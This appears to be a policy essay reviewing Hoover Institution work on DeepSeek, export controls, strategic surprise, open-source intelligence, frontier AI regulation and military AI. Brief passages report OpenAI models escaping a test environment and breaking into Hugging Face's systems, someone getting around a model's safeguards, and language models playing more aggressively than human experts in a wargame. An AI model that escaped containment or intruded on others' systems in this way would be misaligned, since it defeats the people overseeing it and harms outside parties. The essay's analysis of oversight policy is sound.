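*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a brief for policymakers, presents its findings as a challenge to the idea that America has a natural lead in talent. The Hoover Institution summarized the lesson as a warning that the United States can't rely on export controls alone. This claim is modest enough that even a firm supporter of controls could accept it.

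The best argument for controls is that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. A July 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations takes this view in its title, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. R1 is weaker evidence against this argument than it first seemed. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first American rules. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the US government tightened those rules in October 2023. R1 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips bought under the earlier, looser controls.

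Chip smuggling supports the same conclusion. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, opened a hearing in April 2026 by calling it "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement". Smuggling on that scale means that chips are getting past the controls, but also that Chinese buyers want American chips badly enough to break the law, which they would hardly do if Chinese chips were as good. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the strongest American models. The controls are probably part of the reason, though American companies also had a head start and more money.

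The first argument against export controls is that they led DeepSeek to improve its software. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out that engineers who couldn't get the best chips turned to hardware-aware software, programs written to exploit the particular features of the chips they had. The technique was decades old but had fallen out of favor because computing power kept getting cheaper, and buying better hardware was easier than writing better code. Controls made the effort worthwhile again, and what the engineers learned will still be useful if China gets better chips.

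Export controls also did not stop DeepSeek, which released V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026. Chinese models also have users in the United States. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, as Sebastian Mallaby recounted on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

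The evidence from 2026 suggests that controls slow China down without stopping it. Whether that is enough depends on how much a lead of some months is worth. Delay is valuable if a country can turn a short lead in AI into a lasting military or economic advantage, and in that case the United States should enforce the rules more strictly. But if rivals soon match each advance anyway, the United States gains little from the controls and, as the Review's contributors fear, gives China a reason to stop depending on it. Neither the contributors nor Zegart and Johnston estimate what the lead is worth, so their work can't settle the argument.

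### DeepSeek as a strategic surprise

Langan Riekhof, who once ran the CIA's Red Cell, and Lin were more interested in why DeepSeek caught Washington unprepared. In May 2026 the accelerator published their paper, the first general statement of the Tech Futures Lab's purpose. They call the framework provisional.

Earlier writers on strategic surprise mostly studied attacks, such as Pearl Harbor, in which an enemy meant to catch its victim off guard. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that a technology can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The lab's definition has three parts: overturned assumptions, a changed strategic domain and a major response. They describe six ways such a surprise can happen over a technology's life:

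- A revolutionary discovery emerges. Penicillin is their example, and cold fusion would have been another if it had worked.
- An expected technology arrives early. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years before American intelligence thought it would.
- People find a new use for something familiar, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they put grenades on hobby drones.
- A technology spreads faster than rules and customs can adapt. Facebook went from a college network to a major source of the world's news in about a decade.
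- Harm or upheaval appears much later and somewhere else, as with asbestos, which industry used widely before anyone knew it caused cancer.
- Several technologies compound one another. The internet changed daily life only once people had personal computers and smartphones.

DeepSeek easily meets the first part of the definition. Policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale and that progress required the most advanced chips. R1 undermined both assumptions. It best fits two of the six categories, early arrival and new uses for old methods, though the paper doesn't assign it to one.

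It is less clear that R1 changed a strategic domain. American companies kept their lead, so R1 mainly changed what people believed about the AI race. The stronger case for a strategic change is in open-weight models, where Chinese developers came out ahead and won users abroad.

The last part of the definition, a major response, is the hardest to satisfy. After Sputnik, the United States created the research agency now called DARPA. Langan Riekhof and Lin call R1 a strategic shock but name no comparable response.

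They admit that, because a surprise counts as strategic only if it calls for a major response, the label is partly "a somewhat discretionary decision" by policymakers. This is a problem for a paper about warning, because a trivial development would count as strategic if officials panicked over it, while one they dismissed would not have counted when they could still have acted, even if it later proved disastrous. The paper could instead base the label on what would probably happen if the government did nothing. That is also hard to judge, but it doesn't depend on how officials react.

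They attribute the shock to how seldom officials and researchers talked. Most AI researchers were not surprised by R1, they write, because Chinese publications, patents and business activity had shown the country's progress all along. The Washington Times (2025) reported a different account from Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies. She said DeepSeek stunned both government and industry. She also said OpenAI had briefed senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, before releasing its first reasoning model, and had told them it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 came out about four months after that release. So at least some officials had heard a roughly accurate estimate, yet the government was still shocked. More meetings may help, but officials also have to believe what they hear and plan for it.

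Some of the paper's remedies address this. Langan Riekhof and Lin want governments to scan research papers, patents and foreign business activity continuously, using AI to speed up the work. They also want red teams of scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints. The red teams are their best idea, because a team told to build a competitive model with China's chips might well have rediscovered hardware-aware software. Finally, they want leaders to rehearse responses to events such as a quantum computer becoming able to break today's encryption and expose old secrets.

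The official devil's advocate is a less certain remedy. The paper notes that American and Israeli intelligence have had contrarian units for decades, but its own list of surprises includes the attacks of September 11 and October 7. It proposes placing the new contrarian beside policymakers, who could then be forced to prepare for unlikely events as well as discuss them. That might work better, though people easily learn to ignore a colleague whose job is to disagree. The paper also acknowledges that the main difficulty is picking out the developments that matter from a mass of public data, and it offers no method for ranking them.

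### Intelligence agencies and open sources

Zegart had argued for years that spy agencies neglect public information. In *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* she described five changes technology has forced on them: more threats, more speed, more data, more customers and more competitors. The customers now include technology companies and voters, who lack security clearances. The competitors are private groups that can do work that once required a superpower. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than two hundred new missile silos in China.

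AI is part of her answer to the flood of data. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview from shortly before the book came out, she proposed having machines search for things such as missile sites so that analysts could think about what a leader like Kim Jong-un intends. She thought people were much better than machines at judging intentions.

More money alone won't solve the problem. In *I Spy a Problem*, a chapter in a Hoover volume on defense budgeting, Zegart (2023) calculated that US intelligence spending rose 49 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2022, while the agencies lost ground to everyone else. She blames the way they are organized. She argues that agencies that exist to steal secrets will always value secrets most, so open-source work gets too little money and attention.

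She therefore wants a separate open-source agency, the nineteenth member of the intelligence community. Since its work would be unclassified, it could open offices in cities such as Austin and Seattle and hire engineers without waiting months or years for clearances. It could test new software and pass whatever worked on to the secret agencies. It would also work closely with outside groups such as Bellingcat, a network of amateur investigators. Zegart doesn't claim it could replace spies. A satellite picture can reveal a silo but not what China's leaders plan to do with it, and amateurs make mistakes, as when Reddit users identified two innocent men as suspects after the Boston Marathon bombing.

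The main objection is that eighteen agencies already struggle to work together. Zegart shares this concern and said she had been reluctant to propose another. She replies that air power never got the attention it needed until the Air Force became a separate service after the Second World War. This is a good argument for giving open-source work its own budget and a powerful advocate, but it doesn't show that coordination would be manageable. Her own research on September 11 is a reason to worry, since it describes how the CIA waited more than a year to tell the FBI about two of the hijackers. An agency that shares unclassified reports would face fewer barriers than the CIA did. But a strong open-source office with its own budget inside an existing agency might bring many of the same benefits, and Zegart rejects that option mainly because she believes secret agencies can't change their habits.

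DeepSeek supports Zegart's case for an open-source agency in one respect, because the signs were public and it was nobody's main job to read them. AI has also made the problem harder since 2022. In an October 2026 interview, summarized in Morgan's *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (2026), Zegart stressed that private companies increasingly hold the expertise in frontier technology, which leaves the government with blind spots. She warned of a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. What a company knows about an unreleased model is neither a foreign secret nor public information, so an open-source agency would miss it. Zegart also wants independent testing of such models.

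Foreign spies are interested in the same knowledge. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. An open-source agency could keep officials informed about what Chinese laboratories publish, but catching a spy inside an American laboratory would still require secret sources and companies willing to report a theft.

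## Proposals on frontier AI, regulation and military use

The accelerator has not issued an institutional position on AI regulation. Hoover's main proposals on the subject come from fellows writing for other programs or on their own behalf, and these fellows disagree about how much governments can achieve. Speaking only for herself, Zegart has called for independent testing of frontier models.

### A defense agenda for AI

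The earliest of the major proposals came from the Hoover Workshops on Urgent Security Choices, led by Philip Zelikow, a historian who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States and its allies to find out what their worst enemies could do with the most advanced models. Zelikow wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation; and Eric Schmidt, who also advises the Review.

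In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow divided the security agenda for AI into three parts: the military's use of AI, for instance to pick targets; the safety of private products whose failure could kill thousands of people; and what hostile states or groups might build on purpose. He and his co-authors left military uses to others and concentrated on the other two.

They want governments to be able to assess these threats themselves because a hostile state could train a model on military or criminal data for a purpose that no business would consider. A company would earn nothing by studying such a model and would lack the secret intelligence needed to do it well. Even for ordinary products, they think companies "should not grade their own homework". Private firms could still run most of the tests, as long as officials can judge the work and explain the results to the public.

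Assessment is one of three missions for governments, which would also develop countermeasures and prepare society for attacks that get through. To do this they would have to build some dangerous models, much as virologists grow a pathogen to make a vaccine. Zelikow and colleagues call this a "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity". The plan is dangerous because a thief who copied such a model could spread it faster than any virus. They accept that the work needs the strictest security, which RAND researchers doubt is feasible without a lot of government help. That security did not exist in 2024 and would have to be in place before the work began.

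Governments can't match the companies' money and staff, so the plan depends on a partnership between the two. The Defense Production Act already lets a president compel firms to take part and claim the output of chipmakers such as Nvidia. Zelikow and colleagues would prefer to offer companies contracts, faster building permits and access to electricity, and ask them to take on duties in return. For example, a company that received such help could not use it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

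The authors propose three circles of international cooperation:

- A small defense coalition, built around the American and British AI safety institutes, would study the most dangerous abilities in secret.
- A suppliers' group would bring together the countries that produce advanced AI and its hardware. China could join.
- A wide scientific forum would share what researchers know about the risks, as the international panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio already does.

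They don't think nuclear arms control is a good model for AI. Companies control the technology, and governments have not yet worked out how enemies might use it. Even the first nuclear arms agreement took the United States and the Soviet Union eighteen years to reach.

The paper is stricter on open-weight models. It proposes a presumption against releasing a frontier model's weights until independent experts have evaluated the model. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards and retrain it on, for example, virology papers. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators remove the safeguards and retrain the model in the same ways before release.

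It is less clear who would enforce this presumption. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that his group had not called for mandates to ban research, and the essay relies mainly on lawsuits. If a public institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its benefits, a developer who released it anyway could face ruinous damages. That might deter an American company, but it would do little to deter the Chinese companies that now make the best open-weight models.

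Restricting open-weight models has also become politically harder. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had signed a letter in July urging the government not to ban them. Zelikow and colleagues had foreseen that restrictions might fail, and argued that governments would then have even more need to understand the threats. This argument has held up better than their presumption against release.

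### Koonin's case against regulating development

Steven Koonin, the physicist who covers energy for the accelerator, is far more skeptical about control. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover working paper from June that gives only his own views, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. But he objects to regulating the development of more capable models, based on three premises.

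The first is that nobody can verify compliance. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count stocks of uranium. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin believes AI leaves no comparable trace, because a data center that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

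Koonin's second premise is that countries keep agreements when compliance is easy and break them when it is hard. He cites climate treaties, which have achieved far less than promised. AI brings military power as well as wealth, so countries would be more tempted to cheat. Democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states did as they liked, so a treaty would restrain only the countries that worry him least.

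The third premise concerns domestic politics. Few people lose anything when a country gives up nuclear weapons, but limits on AI could mean slower drug discovery and worse weather forecasts. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose such limits until some government drops them. He adds that Americans who protest against AI mostly object to how companies use it, not to the country's lead in developing it.

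From this he concludes that governments should give up on approving models before release and on a comprehensive treaty. After admitting openly what rules can't do, they should:

- require frontier developers in the United States to record their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and show the records in confidence to a government body
- protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and model weights against theft
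- keep American and allied companies at the frontier
- negotiate narrow bans, for instance on using AI to design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems
- pay for interpretability research, which could make future models easier to inspect

The premise about verification is the weakest of the three. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. By 2024 Meta had released a model almost six times that size, and training at the frontier takes vast amounts of electricity and advanced chips. Zelikow and colleagues noted that outside China, just six economies dominate the supply of that hardware. Governments could therefore count and inspect the hardware, at least for the largest projects. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can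 limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Koonin's argument is stronger for models some way behind the frontier, which many more people can train or download, so controls on the largest projects would only delay the risks.

Koonin's recommendations also undercut his case against domestic rules. If American companies stay at the frontier, American law will apply to the most capable models before equally capable ones exist elsewhere. A company could move abroad to escape supervision, as Koonin argues, but it would still need advanced chips, and the US government has some control over who gets them.

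The argument from self-interest is stronger, since rivals need a reason to keep a treaty, but some Hoover scholars think they have one. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), a paper for Hoover's Applied History Working Group, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. According to Koonin's summary, Ferguson wants a quick détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. The two papers, both published in June 2026, reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether such a deal is worth seeking.

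### Independent testing and corporate power

Zegart made her call for testing in October 2026 on a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, where she is also a senior fellow. According to Morgan, she discussed why frontier models need independent testing and what that summer's break-in at Hugging Face showed about concentrated corporate power.

The incident illustrates both problems. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and Perrigo reported that the company's employees did not notice for several days. A single company had designed the test, built the enclosure and monitored it, but another company suffered the consequences.

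But pre-deployment testing would not have prevented this, because the models were still in internal testing when they escaped. To prevent it, outside examiners would have had to start long before release and check the enclosure as well as the models. Koonin's requirement to record incidents would at least have given officials a way to learn of the escape, though only after OpenAI knew about it.

Testing would also do little about concentrated power. Independent examiners could tell the public what a company's model can do, but the company would still own the model and the computers it runs on. Expensive tests could even strengthen the largest companies, since small competitors would find them harder to afford. A government that wanted to reduce that power would also need competition policy, or public computing resources like those the Review's contributors want for universities.

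### An agenda for 2027

Zelikow returned to the subject on December 2, 2026, with *Charting a Course through the Storm*, which he wrote for a Hoover team after private workshops with leading companies, governments and outside experts. In 2024 he had been planning for dangers that might arrive, but he now thought the crisis had begun. According to the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*, his main reason for not relying on new regulation was that a formal federal system would come too late to restore public trust.

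The report separates "vertical" hazards, which would come from future rogue models, from "horizontal" dangers that companies and governments already face, especially in cyberspace. The two need different remedies. A government worried about a rogue model can concentrate on the few companies able to build one, but once many people have models that can find flaws in software, every hospital, bank and power company has to defend itself.

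The break-in at Hugging Face belongs to both categories and shows how a vertical hazard can become a horizontal one. Perrigo noted that open models were widely thought to be three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack. If so, anyone could download a model with similar abilities before a new regulator was staffed.

Zelikow's first proposal is an independent nonprofit institute, sponsored by industry, that would quickly pool the best engineering practices and share standards as they develop. It would have to cover "the system, not just a few developers", so that companies that defend networks could benefit as well as companies that build models.

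Under the proposal, the government would respond as it would to an emergency, using its existing powers and money. It would make its pre-deployment reviews more transparent so that the public could see why officials trust a model. These reviews are voluntary. According to Koonin, a June 2026 executive order invited developers to share models with federal evaluators but ruled out interpreting the order as a licensing requirement.

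Zelikow also proposes a joint warning center that would combine information from every source, foreign and domestic, a natural idea for someone who worked on the 9/11 Commission. If companies told the center what they know about their unreleased models, it would fill a gap in Zegart's plan for an open-source agency. The center would need firm limits on what it could collect about Americans, because the division between foreign and domestic intelligence exists partly to protect them.

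### Can industry's own institute bind industry?

The obvious objection to the institute is that it would be funded by the companies it is meant to restrain. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* both argue that voluntary arrangements are not enough.

A body funded by industry can still regulate it. FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, lives on fees and fines from the firms it oversees, but it can punish them because federal law makes most brokers join and a government agency supervises it. By September 2026 the largest AI companies were planning a similar body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026)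 adds that they had first wanted federal oversight. Without a law behind it, this industry-funded body would lack FINRA's authority, and a company could ignore any standard it disliked.

Zelikow's institute has the same weakness. The 2024 essay suggests a partial answer, since courts often consider industry standards when deciding whether a company was careless. A developer that ignored the institute's advice might therefore lose a lawsuit. But courts usually act after the harm is done, which is a serious limitation if the harm is an epidemic.

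The centrist think tank Third Way offers a stricter alternative. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) wants Congress to require developers to submit frontier models for review before release, and to block the release of any model that fails. Either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI safety institute, or private auditors licensed by the government could review the models. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small and wants at least $100 million a year.

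Sexton acknowledges that auditors could become rubber stamps because developers would pay them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July, would give an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model. But the bill does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released, and Zelikow's institute, as Hoover describes it, would not make that decision either.

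Supporters of light-touch regulation argue that mandatory review would slow useful products and give officials too much power. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed an October agreement between the White House and leading companies as a path toward self-regulation, though he thought it left questions open. People who share this view could accept Zelikow's institute fairly easily, because nobody would have to obey it. Koonin adds the practical objection that a test before release can't cover every use of a model that people will adapt to thousands of tasks.

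But events in June 2026 complicate the case for leaving things as they are. Another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and told administration officials. The government then issued an export-control directive that cut off access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton contrasts this with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities but faced no such order.

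This supports Zelikow's claim that the government can act quickly under existing law. It also shows that officials can already block a model with no published test and no duty to give reasons. The better public explanations Zelikow wants would help, but an administration could stop giving them at any time. A law that set out the test, the deadline and the right to appeal would restrain the government as well as the companies, so people who distrust regulators ought to like it. The institute and the warning center are worth starting at once because they don't have to wait for Congress, but they are a poor substitute for a decision by someone with legal authority on whether a dangerous model may be released.

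### Military purchasing, cyber risk and AI in a crisis

The accelerator has been more willing to advise on defense. In March 2025 it published a paper by Dan Berkenstock, who co-founded the satellite company Skybox Imaging, and Jon Chung on matching venture capital to military purchasing. Venture investors expect a young company to grow fast, but the Pentagon usually plans its budgets years ahead, so a startup can build a prototype that soldiers like and still run out of money before the first large order. Faster purchasing would help with AI in particular, because a model can be out of date before a budget request for it becomes law. It would also leave less time for testing, so this kind of reform needs good evaluators as much as investors.

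Herbert Lin's work on cyber risk shows why military software needs security as well as speed. His book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), published four years before the accelerator's launch, examines how hackers could affect nuclear forces. Some of the systems that warn of a nuclear attack also serve conventional forces. If an enemy broke into one of them to gain an advantage in a conventional war, US officials might think a nuclear strike was coming. Lin advises the military to limit its demand for new functions in nuclear systems, because each one adds complexity and gives attackers more opportunities. The same reasoning applies to adding AI to those systems, and it supports Koonin's proposal to ban AI-enabled attacks against them.

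Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who directs Hoover's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, warned in an essay that growing dependence on AI in American and Chinese defense decisions could end badly. The Hoover Institution's *AI and the Risk of Conflict with China* (2025) describes the essay.

Schneider had helped test part of this concern in an experiment led by Max Lamparth, now a research fellow at the accelerator. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then had language models simulate the teams in the same crisis.

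People and models broadly agreed on strategy but often differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. These discussions were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the simulated teams did, which is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how a particular opponent will behave.

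The experiment can't show which side chose better, since experts in a game may also misjudge a real crisis. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at playing a character. But because the results were sensitive to the setup, any military that wants a model's advice should run the same crisis many times, with different models and instructions, before it trusts a single answer.
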